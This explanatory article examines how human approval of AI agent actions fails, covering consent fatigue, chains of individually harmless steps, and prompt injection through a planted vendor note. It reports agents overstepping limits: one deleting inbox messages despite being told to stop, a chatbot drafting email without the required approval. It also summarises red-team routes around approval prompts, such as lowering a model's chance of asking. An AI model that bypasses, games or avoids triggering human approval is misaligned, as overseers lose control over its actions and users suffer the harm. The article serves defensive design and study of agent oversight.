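# How human approval of AI agent actions fails: consent fatigue and chains of small steps

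## How AI agents ask for permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools to run commands, edit files, search an inbox or send messages, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes answers. Because these actions have effects in the world, many agents stop before some of them and ask a person to allow or refuse. This request is called an approval prompt. Human-in-the-loop control is the broader term for any safeguard that requires a person's decision before an action goes ahead.

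Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported in June 2026 that human approval was the safeguard it defeated most consistently in a year of tests. Two of the reasons it gave are easy to confuse: people stop reading prompts that keep coming, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harm that no single prompt shows.

GitHub's *Allowing tools*, the documentation for its command-line coding agent, explains why the agent asks for permission. A shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can do anything the user's own account can do, including deleting files, installing packages and pushing code.

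The model produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call that names one action and its exact arguments. The software around the model carries out the call. Permission systems work between the call and its execution. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a common standard for tool calls, the Model Context Protocol, in which the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and then sends calls to it. A program between the two can apply permission rules before it forwards anything.

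Telling an agent to ask first is therefore much weaker than running it inside software that makes it stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, says in its documentation that the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions to the model only shape what it tries to do.

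### One task, four prompts

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in this mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer asks it to find out why the login test fails and fix the problem.

The agent searches the project for the login code and opens two files. Claude Code does this without asking the developer, because it treats a built-in set of commands as read-only. Then the agent proposes an edit, and the first prompt appears. The developer can allow that one edit, or allow edits until the session ends.

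Next the agent needs to run the tests. The second prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that interprets typed commands). Below it stand the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a line stating that it requires approval. The developer then has four choices:

- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs it and saves an allow rule, a standing permission, in the project's settings. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers the command with any arguments, in every later session in that project.
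- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the person's place.
- "No" ends the agent's turn. If the developer types a reason, Claude Code passes it to the model and the agent carries on from there.

Committing the fix and pushing it to the team's shared repository bring two more prompts.

The approval prompt for the test command shows nothing about the edit the developer approved a minute earlier. This is usually harmless, but `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define as its tests, so its effect depends on files the agent may already have changed. The developer cannot tell from the prompt alone what the command will do.

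Four prompts are easy to tolerate, but longer jobs bring more. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the reporter counted nine stops for approval in one early test and 13 in another, with a new one each time the agent checked a word count. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) put the number at dozens for a single request to restructure a program's login module.

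### Ways to ask less often

Every other arrangement spares the person some of these interruptions, and each gives something up for it.

A person can approve an agent's plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a proposal without editing the source code. The person can send the plan back for more work, accept it and review each edit, or accept it and switch to auto mode. In auto mode, the person has approved a description of future work, and a model checks whether each action is acceptable.

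Allow rules approve a whole class of actions in advance, and that class can be narrow or broad. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule for `git log *` permits commands that display a project's history, while `git *` permits everything the version-control program can do, including publishing code. People can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action even if an allow rule permits it. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar choices for the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code. When prompted, a person can approve a command once, for the session or always, and can approve a command prefix, a single website, or a file or folder. Both companies caution that such rules match the text of a command and can miss the same action written another way. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands a convenience and "not a security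 boundary".

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network connections a program can use. With a sandbox, whether an agent has to ask for permission depends on where an action reaches rather than what the action is. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, uses one. In its usual preset, Codex reads, edits and runs commands freely inside the project folder, and asks only when it needs to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The limits apply even when nobody is paying attention, but they don't stop a permitted action that the user didn't want.

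An automated reviewer still checks individual actions, but the person no longer approves most of them. Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or appear to come from hostile content the agent has read. Along with each action to judge, Claude Code sends the reviewer the user's messages and most earlier tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so text planted in a file or web page cannot steer the reviewer directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person.

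The reviewer also follows limits the user has typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", but only while the message remains there. Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove a limit. It recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

In bypass mode, Claude Code runs almost every call without asking for permission. The exceptions are calls that match a deny or ask rule and a few special cases, such as deleting the user's home directory. Anthropic advises using this mode only in an isolated environment.

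The products use different names for much the same settings, and they now differ in where a new user starts.

| Who decides on a risky action | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Manual | Manual permissions (default) | `untrusted`, or `on-request` at the edge of the sandbox (usual preset) |
| A model | Auto mode (default in terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283) | Assisted permissions | Auto-review |
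| Nobody | `bypassPermissions` | Allow all | `never`, combined with full access |

The models in the middle row differ in which actions they review. Copilot's judge assesses every tool call and passes those it does not approve to the user. Codex's reviewer, which is off by default, assesses only requests that would otherwise go to the user.

### What is common

Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. These were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in chat mode and in agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They granted each agent a few permissions where the product offered any, gave it tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions to see whether the withdrawal took effect.

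Four of the five agents prompted the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not grant it in advance. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required. When agents did not prompt, Michael and Roesner usually found that a model made the decision and that users could see or adjust little about it.

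Only three of the 21 research proposals have a person judge actions as they come up. Twelve try to reduce the work of specifying permissions, for instance by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request. Eleven express their rules in a formal system that a computer can check, and twelve enforce them by fixed code or the user's own answer, without a model's judgment. None fully achieves all three of these aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, which most of the commercial products allow.

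Wang and colleagues counted the permission mechanisms in 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules, so most combined more than one. They wrote that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code's current default comes much closer to doing so than any system they described, though it still applies rules and can fall back to prompting the user.

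### What an approval has to do

An approval protects people only if the prompt appears, the person reads it, the prompt contains the evidence needed to decide, and the action that runs is the one the person approved. Each way human approval fails breaks one of these four conditions.

Often no prompt appears because the user has set an allow rule or turned on a bypass mode. It is worse when the user expects a prompt and none appears. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and it created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow"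 and "Blocked", so no setting guaranteed that the user could decide each time.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons a reviewer might not read a prompt carefully, habituation and automation bias. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research on security warnings to argue that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output as correct and to stop looking for evidence against it. It doesn't require repetition, so it can affect even the first prompt of the day if the reviewer already trusts the agent. Consent fatigue, which many writers call approval fatigue, is the resulting decline in attention as approval prompts pile up. People approve most prompts, but most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is weak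 evidence of fatigue. It is also weak evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, which a "don't ask again" button more or less invites software to do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence that never reaches the user's screen. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads diverts it from the user's task. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw rows that the user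 has forbidden the agent to send.

Hossain and colleagues call such a case a cumulative violation, meaning a breach that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. If the agent had proposed sending the file to a prohibited address, the breach would have been a local violation, visible in the request itself. To catch a cumulative violation, a reviewer needs to know what the user originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt shows only part of what the agent is about to do, and neither the original permission nor the connecting steps.

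Even a well-informed approval does little good if the action that runs is not the one the person approved. The prompt may show the agent's own paraphrase of an action, or the arguments may change after the person agrees. Hossain and colleagues want the prompt to show the actual tool, file and recipient that a trusted recorder captured, and they want a new check whenever the arguments change. Claude Code has a similar safeguard for its automated reviewer and can refuse to run an action if a user's add-on script changes it after the review.

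### Inattention and missing information

The raw invoice rows reached the auditor through what security researchers would call an incremental action chain, a series of steps that are each minor or permitted but together have a serious or forbidden effect. An agent that misreads its task can produce such a chain without an attacker's involvement.

Approval can fail because the reviewer lacks information or because the reviewer lacks attention, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. A reviewer who never tired would catch every violation visible in an individual prompt. They would still approve sending the invoice file, because the request is accurate but omits the one fact that matters. An ordinary reviewer shown the full history of each action would have that fact on the screen, but would still miss it if they had stopped reading by the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

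The obvious remedy for each problem can also worsen the other. Allow rules reduce the number of prompts, but a step that runs under a rule gets no human review, and it may be the step that would have revealed the chain. Adding history to every prompt supplies the missing evidence but makes each prompt slower to read. A bare record of approvals doesn't show which problem an organisation has, because a request is logged as "approved" whether the reviewer barely looked at it or examined it carefully without the relevant facts.

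## What Microsoft's red team found in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's red team had described both inattentive and uninformed reviewers before its June 2026 report. In April 2025 it published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, which covers both problems and lists 27 ways AI agents can fail.

Much of the catalogue was a forecast. Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside developers who were building agents, then worked through current and planned designs with Microsoft's research, security and product groups. They also tried to make existing systems fail and reviewed code and threat models (written accounts of who might attack a system and how). When Microsoft announced the catalogue, it said the work began with the red team's tests of the company's own agents. In 2026, the team called the catalogue "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions can be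 true, but nearly every entry gives an imagined scenario and no test result, so readers can't tell which failures the team had already seen and which it only expected.

The exception is an experiment on an email assistant that kept a long-term memory. Bryan and colleagues planted a false instruction in that memory, and the assistant forwarded internal correspondence to an outsider for four of ten test emails. When they told the assistant to check its memory before replying, the rate rose above 80%. The assistant didn't ask anyone to approve the stored instruction or the forwarding. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can go wrong without an approval step, but it didn't test how people behave when there is one.

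### Two entries on approval

Bryan and colleagues define human-in-the-loop bypass as an attacker exploiting "a logic flaw or human flaw" in the approval process, either to get around the control or to convince the user to approve a malicious action. The term covers two very different events, one in which no prompt appears and one in which the user sees the prompt and approves the action. A developer could fix every flaw in the software's logic and still have a user who approves everything.

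Their example is of the second kind of event. An attacker exploits a flaw in the agent's workflow to make the agent attempt the same malicious action many times. Each attempt produces an approval request, and the user eventually gets tired of reviewing them and approves the action.

This technique predates AI agents. Bryan and colleagues cite attacks on multi-factor authentication, in which someone with a stolen password triggers login requests on the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. They also cite research on cookie banners, as part of a longer history of difficulty getting meaningful consent from software users.

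Later evidence gives less support to their explanation of why agents make consent fatigue more dangerous. They expected autonomous agents to ask people for approval less often, either only for high-value actions or once for each combination of agent and action. Each approval would then protect more, so defeating one would do more damage. This assumes that users aren't already fatigued and that the attacker has to tire them out. But the prompt counts from coding agents in 2026 show that ordinary work can generate enough approval requests to cause fatigue, and an attacker may only need to get one bad request in among them.

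A separate entry covers "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", where the agent asks for approval but gives the person too little information to decide. In its example, an agent needs the user's approval to send email. It decides to send a sensitive document to several addresses, but asks only whether it may send an email, without mentioning the recipients or the contents. The user approves, and the document reaches people who should not have it.

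Bryan and colleagues classify bypass as a security failure and the thin prompt as a safety failure, presumably because the email example has no attacker. This division is a little misleading, because an attacker can also benefit from a thin prompt, and users can tire of approval requests even when no one is attacking.

They also mention a version of this problem that better prompts can't fix. An organisation that hands a job over to agents may gradually lose the people who understand it. Its reviewers could then have all the required information on screen and still be unable to judge it.

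The team's advice on approval was fairly general at this stage. Developers should make sure that the information a user needs for informed consent exists and reaches the user, and should keep logs that let others audit the agent afterwards. But according to mbgsec's *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan, who led the work, named human-in-the-loop bypass in May 2025 as one of four "more immediate challenges", along with agent compromise, prompt injection and memory poisoning.

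### What a year of tests added

The red team revised the catalogue in June 2026, after testing deployed agents for twelve months. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, Microsoft's blog post summarising the revision, the team called human-in-the-loop bypass "the most consistently exploited failure mode, at very high frequency". It rated prompt injection and memory poisoning slightly lower, at "high frequency", though it considered injection the most reliable way to get a first foothold. Injection lets an attacker influence what the agent tries to do, and the approval step is supposed to stop the agent from carrying it out.

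The testers got past human approval in three ways. One was consent fatigue, which the 2025 catalogue had described only as a scenario. Microsoft doesn't report who the reviewers were, how many prompts they saw, or how long they took to approve something they should have refused.

Another route was to exploit agents in which the model itself decides whether an action is serious enough to need a person's approval. Microsoft calls this "probabilistic invocation", because a model's judgment varies with what it has just read. The same action might trigger an approval prompt one time and not the next. An attacker who can influence what the model reads can make the prompt less likely, and without a prompt even a careful person has no chance to review the action.

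Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* treats this arrangement as the critical mistake in designing human review. It argues that a model that "reasons its way out of escalating" is showing the behaviour that the review should catch. An ambiguous instruction can have the same effect as a hostile one. The Claude chatbot's unapproved email draft was much the same problem, with no attacker involved.

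Microsoft made the point again in its annual Digital Defense Report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* dates to October 1, 2026. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes the report as calling overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the system an attacker can manipulate is often the same one that decides whether to ask a human. Microsoft says little more than "often" about how common this arrangement is.

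The remaining route was the incremental action chain, which Microsoft describes as a series of steps where no single step clearly warranted review, although the combined outcome did. If a rule checks one action at a time, no step in the chain gives it grounds to prompt a person for approval. If it does prompt, the person sees no reason to refuse, as with the invoice file.

The testers found these chains highly effective and hard to detect. They said the same of session context contamination, a related failure in which an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safeguard at any step. Microsoft concluded that detection requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems did not do. The post does not test whether such analysis works well enough to rely on.

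Many of the red team's highest-impact attacks depended on knowing an agent's internal details, such as its tools, its standing instructions or the logic that triggers an approval prompt. Testers often got these details by simply asking the agent. An attacker who knows which actions trigger a prompt can much more easily avoid triggering one. The 2026 revision calls this kind of leak "capability disclosure", one of its seven new categories.

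### The zero-click cases

The most significant result, according to Microsoft, was that in several engagements an attack that began with outside input ran to its end with no human interaction after someone had started the agent. The consequences included data theft and lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to others on the same network.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The term is slightly loose here because a person did start the agent. But that person made no further decisions, so consent fatigue can't explain these cases.

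Microsoft doesn't explain what happened to the approval step in each case. The model may have skipped the approval request. Each step of the attack may have fallen below the threshold for requiring approval. Or the developers may never have required approval for the harmful action, in which case there was no approval step to bypass. These possibilities need different fixes but look the same to the user.

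Microsoft's testers repeatedly defeated human approval, and some of the tests involved tired reviewers. But the most serious tests Microsoft chose to highlight involved no reviewer at all, so more attentive reviewers would have made no difference in those cases.

The team also concluded that other testers will not find these failures by evaluating the model alone, because the failures depend on how the model, its tools and its permissions work together over a complete task.

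### The changes Microsoft recommends

In 2025 Microsoft advised giving users better information. In its 2026 post, it recommends five specific changes to approval, which it says must resist the patterns its testers used.

- Split compound actions before asking. One request can bundle several operations, and a person who agrees to the bundle may miss the one that matters. Splitting it makes each operation visible, so this change addresses missing information. It does nothing for a chain whose steps already arrive separately, and it can worsen fatigue by adding prompts.
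- Summarise the request from the underlying tool calls. An agent can describe a dangerous action in harmless words, which Microsoft calls "description laundering". A summary built from the actual call would have shown the recipients in the email example. It would not have helped with the invoice file, because that request was already accurate.
- Scale approval to reversibility and reach. An action that affects one file and is easy to undo needs less scrutiny than one that affects many people permanently. This is mainly a remedy for fatigue, because it saves a person's attention for the decisions that deserve it. Its weakness is the incremental chain, since an attacker would want every step to look small and reversible.
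- Trigger prompts by fixed rule. This takes the decision to ask away from the model. In its guidance on defence in depth, Microsoft recommends that developers define the triggers in code and have the software that coordinates the agent enforce them, even in the middle of a tool call. Such a rule can still cover the wrong actions, but nobody can talk it out of asking.
- Watch how often prompts appear and in what pattern. A sudden burst may mean that someone is trying to exhaust the reviewer, as in the 2025 scenario. The signal is weaker when the ordinary workload already produces a steady stream, because one malicious request among sixty routine ones doesn't change the count much.

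Splitting actions adds approval prompts, while scaling approval to an action's seriousness reduces them. A designer could combine the two by splitting a request and asking only about its serious parts. This works when a bundle contains one dangerous operation, but it works badly when the danger comes from the combination, because each part may look too minor to ask about.

None of the five changes shows the reviewer how the pending action relates to earlier steps. Microsoft's remedies for that problem, listed separately under protecting the agent's session, include tracking where material in the agent's working context came from, separating trusted instructions from retrieved content, watching for unusual accumulation, and limiting how much outside content can influence a session. These measures are more relevant to chains of small steps than the five changes are, but Microsoft doesn't connect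 them to what a person sees when asked to approve an action.

Microsoft also gives a shorter list of things to do "this quarter", which repeats four of the five changes to approval but leaves out the fixed rule. The omission is odd, because the fixed rule is the only one of the five that helps when the model would otherwise have acted without approval. All five changes seem to be sensible responses to observed attacks, but the post reports no before-and-after results to show that they work.

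### How far the findings go

The post is a summary that accompanies an updated white paper, and it contains little evidence. It omits how many systems the team tested, which ones they were, and how many attempts failed, and it doesn't define "very high frequency."

"Most consistently exploited" could mean exploited in the most engagements or exploited at the highest success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers tried to bypass approval in 40 engagements and succeeded in 30, while they tried memory poisoning in ten and succeeded in nine. Approval bypass would be the more common finding, but memory poisoning would have the higher success rate, at 90% against 75%. A developer deciding which safeguard to distrust would want to know which comparison Microsoft had made.

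The post also doesn't give the number of successes for each of the three routes, so consent fatigue might account for most of them or very few. Citing the finding as proof that people approve without reading goes beyond what Microsoft reported.

Red teamers are skilled, they are trying to make systems fail, and they can concentrate on whatever seems weakest. Bryan had already named approval as a likely weakness in May 2025, which gave the team good reason to look there. Their success shows that a failure is possible in the systems they tested, but not how likely an ordinary user is to approve something harmful.

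If an organisation claims that a person approves every consequential action its agent takes, showing that a single zero-click chain is possible disproves the claim for that system. Supporting a claim that approval usually catches attacks would require data on how often it does, which the post does not include.

Microsoft's commercial interests conflict, so they don't settle the matter. The company sells agents, so it gains little from announcing that a common safeguard for them keeps failing. But it also sells products for monitoring and governing agents, and customers who distrust approval prompts are more likely to buy those.

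Attacks recorded outside the tests look different. According to Mondaq, Microsoft's Digital Defense Report covers 90 days of attack activity against AI workloads on the company's Azure cloud service. Malicious links passed through model and tool outputs made up 52% of that activity. Attempts to defeat a model's safety training or other protections made up 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Defeated approvals have no separate category, although some could be counted under tools and agents. Microsoft describes attackers as only "beginning to explore" direct attacks on the agents that companies deploy. The red team therefore seems to be ahead of most real attackers, and its test results don't describe the attacks companies face today.

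The same report also covers identity systems. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Microsoft as writing that most of what it exploits there "has nothing to do with AI", and that the core failure is too much standing access. An agent that can reach only a few files can do only limited harm after a bad approval, however that approval came about.

### OWASP's list

OWASP, a community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes lists of software risks that many security programmes use as a baseline. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) is the counterpart to Microsoft's catalogue and the obvious source to compare it with. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises each entry in one line.

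The entry closest to human approval is human–agent trust exploitation. In Microsoft's summary, this means obtaining unsafe approvals or sensitive information by abusing a user's trust and "authority bias", the tendency to defer to an apparent expert. It is closer to automation bias than to consent fatigue because it doesn't require repeated prompts. None of the ten headings or summaries mentions a reviewer with too many requests to handle, so they support Microsoft's finding about fatigue less than they first appear to.

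The overlap that does exist is also not independent confirmation, because members of Microsoft's red team reviewed the OWASP list before publication, and Bryan and his colleague Daniel Jones served on its expert review board.

The entry closest to incremental chains is tool misuse and exploitation, which includes chaining legitimate tools unsafely. Microsoft warns in its introduction to the list that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Incremental chains are harder to stop than such steps, because a person would probably approve every step in the chain.

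## Why approving each step does not approve the outcome

A person can approve every action an agent proposes and still get a result they had forbidden. The invoice task, in which the auditor may receive only summary totals, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### The invoice task, step by step

| What the agent does | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the supplier invoices | Usually nothing | Nothing yet, since the task requires this |
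| Reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions | Usually nothing | The fact that an outsider is now steering the agent |
| Copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` | At most, a request to write a file | The fact that this file will go to the auditor |
| Asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor | A permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name | The origin of the file, and the user's "totals only" restriction |

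Hossain and colleagues specify only the last request. The earlier rows show the requests an agent would make if it asked for permission as Claude Code does in Manual mode.

Copying the rows into a file breaks no rule, because the user restricted only what the auditor may receive, and an agent that reconciles invoices may well need a working file of raw rows. Sending the auditor a file is also fine, because the user asked for that. Sending the auditor the file with the raw rows breaks the restriction, and the user could notice this only at the last approval prompt.

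A reviewer who opened `report.csv` before approving would see the raw rows and could refuse. This defence works here, but it fails when a file's contents don't reveal their origin. A table of totals, for example, looks the same whether the agent computed it from invoices the user had cleared or ones the user had excluded.

Highlighting the recipient on the approval prompt is enough to expose a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. But no highlighting within the call can expose a cumulative violation like this one, because the evidence is in earlier steps.

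### Tracing where a file came from

To supply the missing fact, the software has to record where each file came from without relying on the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues formally define what such a record contains.

Let P be the user's policy: the resources the agent may use, the transformations it may apply, the recipients it may contact and the outcomes the user prohibits. A trusted recorder writes down each thing the agent does as an event. The history up to step t is τₜ = (e₁, …, eₜ), and each event has five parts:

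eₜ = (oₜ, αₜ, Rₜ, Eₜ, ρₜ)

Here o is the operation, such as writing a file, α is its actual arguments, R is the resources involved, E is the effects the recorder observed, and ρ is a set of references to where the material came from.

After each event eₜ, the software updates a running state, Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ), where F is the update procedure. The state contains the current resources, recipients and permissions, as well as a lineage graph, Gₜ, whose links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to".

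When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

Lₜ(z′) ⊇ Lₜ(z₁) ∪ … ∪ Lₜ(zₖ)

Lₜ(z) is the ancestry of z at step t, the set of things it came from. The sign ∪ merges sets, and ⊇ means "contains at least". If z₁ is the raw invoice data and z₂ is the vendor's note, the ancestry of `report.csv` contains both, whatever name the agent gives the file.

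The rule deliberately keeps an input in the ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from it, so a sensitive source never silently drops out of the record. As a result, if an agent reads a confidential contract and then writes a lunch menu, the menu may have a confidential ancestor.

In the invoice case, a rule against sending anything with raw rows in its ancestry would also block the file the user wanted to send, because the summary totals are computed from those rows. So P has to cover transformations as well as recipients. Hossain and colleagues test the phrase "summary totals only" against a record of how the agent derived the outgoing file. The monitor needs that record to distinguish adding the rows up from copying them.

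Before a consequential action a, the monitor works out Φ(Sₜ, a), a summary of the effect the action would have given everything recorded so far. It then returns a verdict, V(P, Sₜ, a), which takes one of three values:

- U, unknown, if the lineage graph is incomplete for this action.
- B, violation, if the record is complete and the predicted effect breaks the policy.
- A, allowed, otherwise.

With only two verdicts, the software would have to treat a gap in the record as either safe or guilty. It would then either allow the actions it has the least information about or present the reviewer with an accusation that has no evidence behind it. In the version that Hossain and colleagues tested, the software blocks both B and U, so the distinction mainly affects whether it can give the reviewer an accurate reason.

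In this notation, P and a are enough to recognise a local violation. Recognising a cumulative violation also requires Sₜ, which a conventional prompt leaves out. The definitions describe what a monitor should compute, but a working monitor only approximates them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught most of their test violations but not all.

### The same action with two histories

A better rule for judging single actions would not remove the need for Sₜ. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a short demonstration. An agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select a version of the code that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route live customer traffic to the selected version. The user's one restriction is that customers must never reach unreviewed code. Compare two runs:

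- Safe: select the unreviewed version, record a review, route traffic to it.
- Unsafe: select the unreviewed version, route traffic to it.

Both runs end with the same action, so a check without memory receives the same input each time and has to give the same answer. It must either permit the breach in one run or block legitimate work in the other. A more intelligent check would have the same problem, as would a perfectly attentive person who judged only from the prompt. Inspecting the system afterwards would reveal the breach, but by then customers would already be using the unreviewed code.

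The same problem arises with running totals. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) considers a rule that caps each transfer of money without counting earlier ones. If the cap were $1,000, for example, ten transfers of $900 would all pass. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends an external message, a combination that no single permission forbids.

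*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a calendar task with a limit on how much they could disclose in total. One agent, running on Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its individual check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A guard that kept a running total prevented every breach. A second agent, running on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the problem varies by model.

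### A rule that depends on past access

Security researchers studied permissions that depend on past actions long before AI agents existed. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* formalised financial firms' existing rule that a market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor.

The example has three sets of files, for Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. The two oil companies compete, so they belong to the same "conflict of interest class", while the bank belongs to another. A new analyst may open any of the three. If she opens Oil Company-A's files, she may still open Bank-A's, but the system must then refuse her access to Oil Company-B's. If she had started with Oil Company-B, the system would refuse Oil Company-A instead, because its decision depends on what she has already read.

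The computer therefore has to keep a table of which files each user has opened. It grants a new request only if each file the user has already opened belongs either to the same company as the new file or to a different conflict class.

Brewer and Nash compared this with the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme that bases access on a file's classification and a person's clearance. If an analyst falls ill, a manager may want a colleague to take over her files. Whether that is safe depends on what the colleague has already opened, which Bell–LaPadula does not record.

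They also found a version of the invoice problem. Suppose one analyst is allowed to read files on Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another is allowed to read files on Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the first copies Oil Company-A's plans into a Bank-A file, the second can read them there without opening a forbidden file. The file's label correctly identifies its owner but, like the name `report.csv`, doesn't show what the file contains.

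To prevent this, Brewer and Nash added a rule that a user may not write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential information. Information that someone has "sanitized", so that nobody can tell which company it concerns, may move freely. The user's exception for summary totals is similar, and in both cases someone has to make sure that the sanitized or summarised version leaves out the sensitive part. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitizing was possible and didn't try to solve that problem.

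Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the writing rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early on, and proposed a modified model. An agent would soon hit the same limit, because it reads widely before it writes anything. A cautious lineage rule avoids an outright ban on writing, but it postpones the hard judgment until the file leaves.

### What extra prompts add

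Many organisations would find it easier to add approval prompts than to build a lineage graph. The arithmetic for a chain of small steps is discouraging. If a reviewer refuses each prompt with probability r, and each decision is independent of the others, the probability of stopping a chain of n steps is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

because the chain finishes only if the reviewer approves all n prompts.

Suppose reviewers refuse 3% of harmless-looking prompts at random. They will stop a harmful five-step chain 14.1% of the time and a harmful 12-step chain 30.6% of the time. They will stop innocent chains of the same length just as often, because the prompts look the same, so asking more often does not help them pick out the harmful chains. If ten of every 1,000 12-step tasks are harmful, reviewers stop about three of the ten and about 303 of the 990 innocent ones, which means a stopped task is no more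 likely to be harmful than any other.

Extra prompts help when each step carries visible evidence of danger. Suppose reviewers catch a dangerous step 13.6% of the time, the figure for human reviewers associated with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five independent prompts would then stop 51.9% of dangerous chains and, at a 3% false-alarm rate per prompt, 14.1% of innocent ones. Stopping 95% of dangerous chains would take 21 such prompts, which would also interrupt 47% of innocent tasks.

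In the invoice task, only the last step breaches the user's instructions, and a conventional prompt doesn't show why. The 3% calculation therefore applies to most of that chain. Splitting an action into more prompts, as Microsoft recommends for bundled requests, improves the odds of catching a problem only if one of the new prompts reveals it.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what real reviewers will do. The assumption of independence is particularly doubtful, since the same person usually answers all the prompts. Suppose 13.6% of reviewers always recognise a certain kind of danger and the rest never do. The average catch rate is unchanged, but reviewers now stop only 13.6% of five-prompt chains, because a reviewer who misses the danger at the first prompt will miss it at the other four.

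Fatigue is another reason the checks are not independent, since each prompt can leave the reviewer with less attention for the next. If the catch rate started at 13.6% and halved after every prompt (an invented rate of decline), five prompts would stop 24.2% of chains, compared with 51.9% at a constant rate.

Some evidence from code review suggests that reviewers approve more over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the early and late decisions of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, so the figures don't isolate fatigue, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that reviewers refuse at a constant rate.

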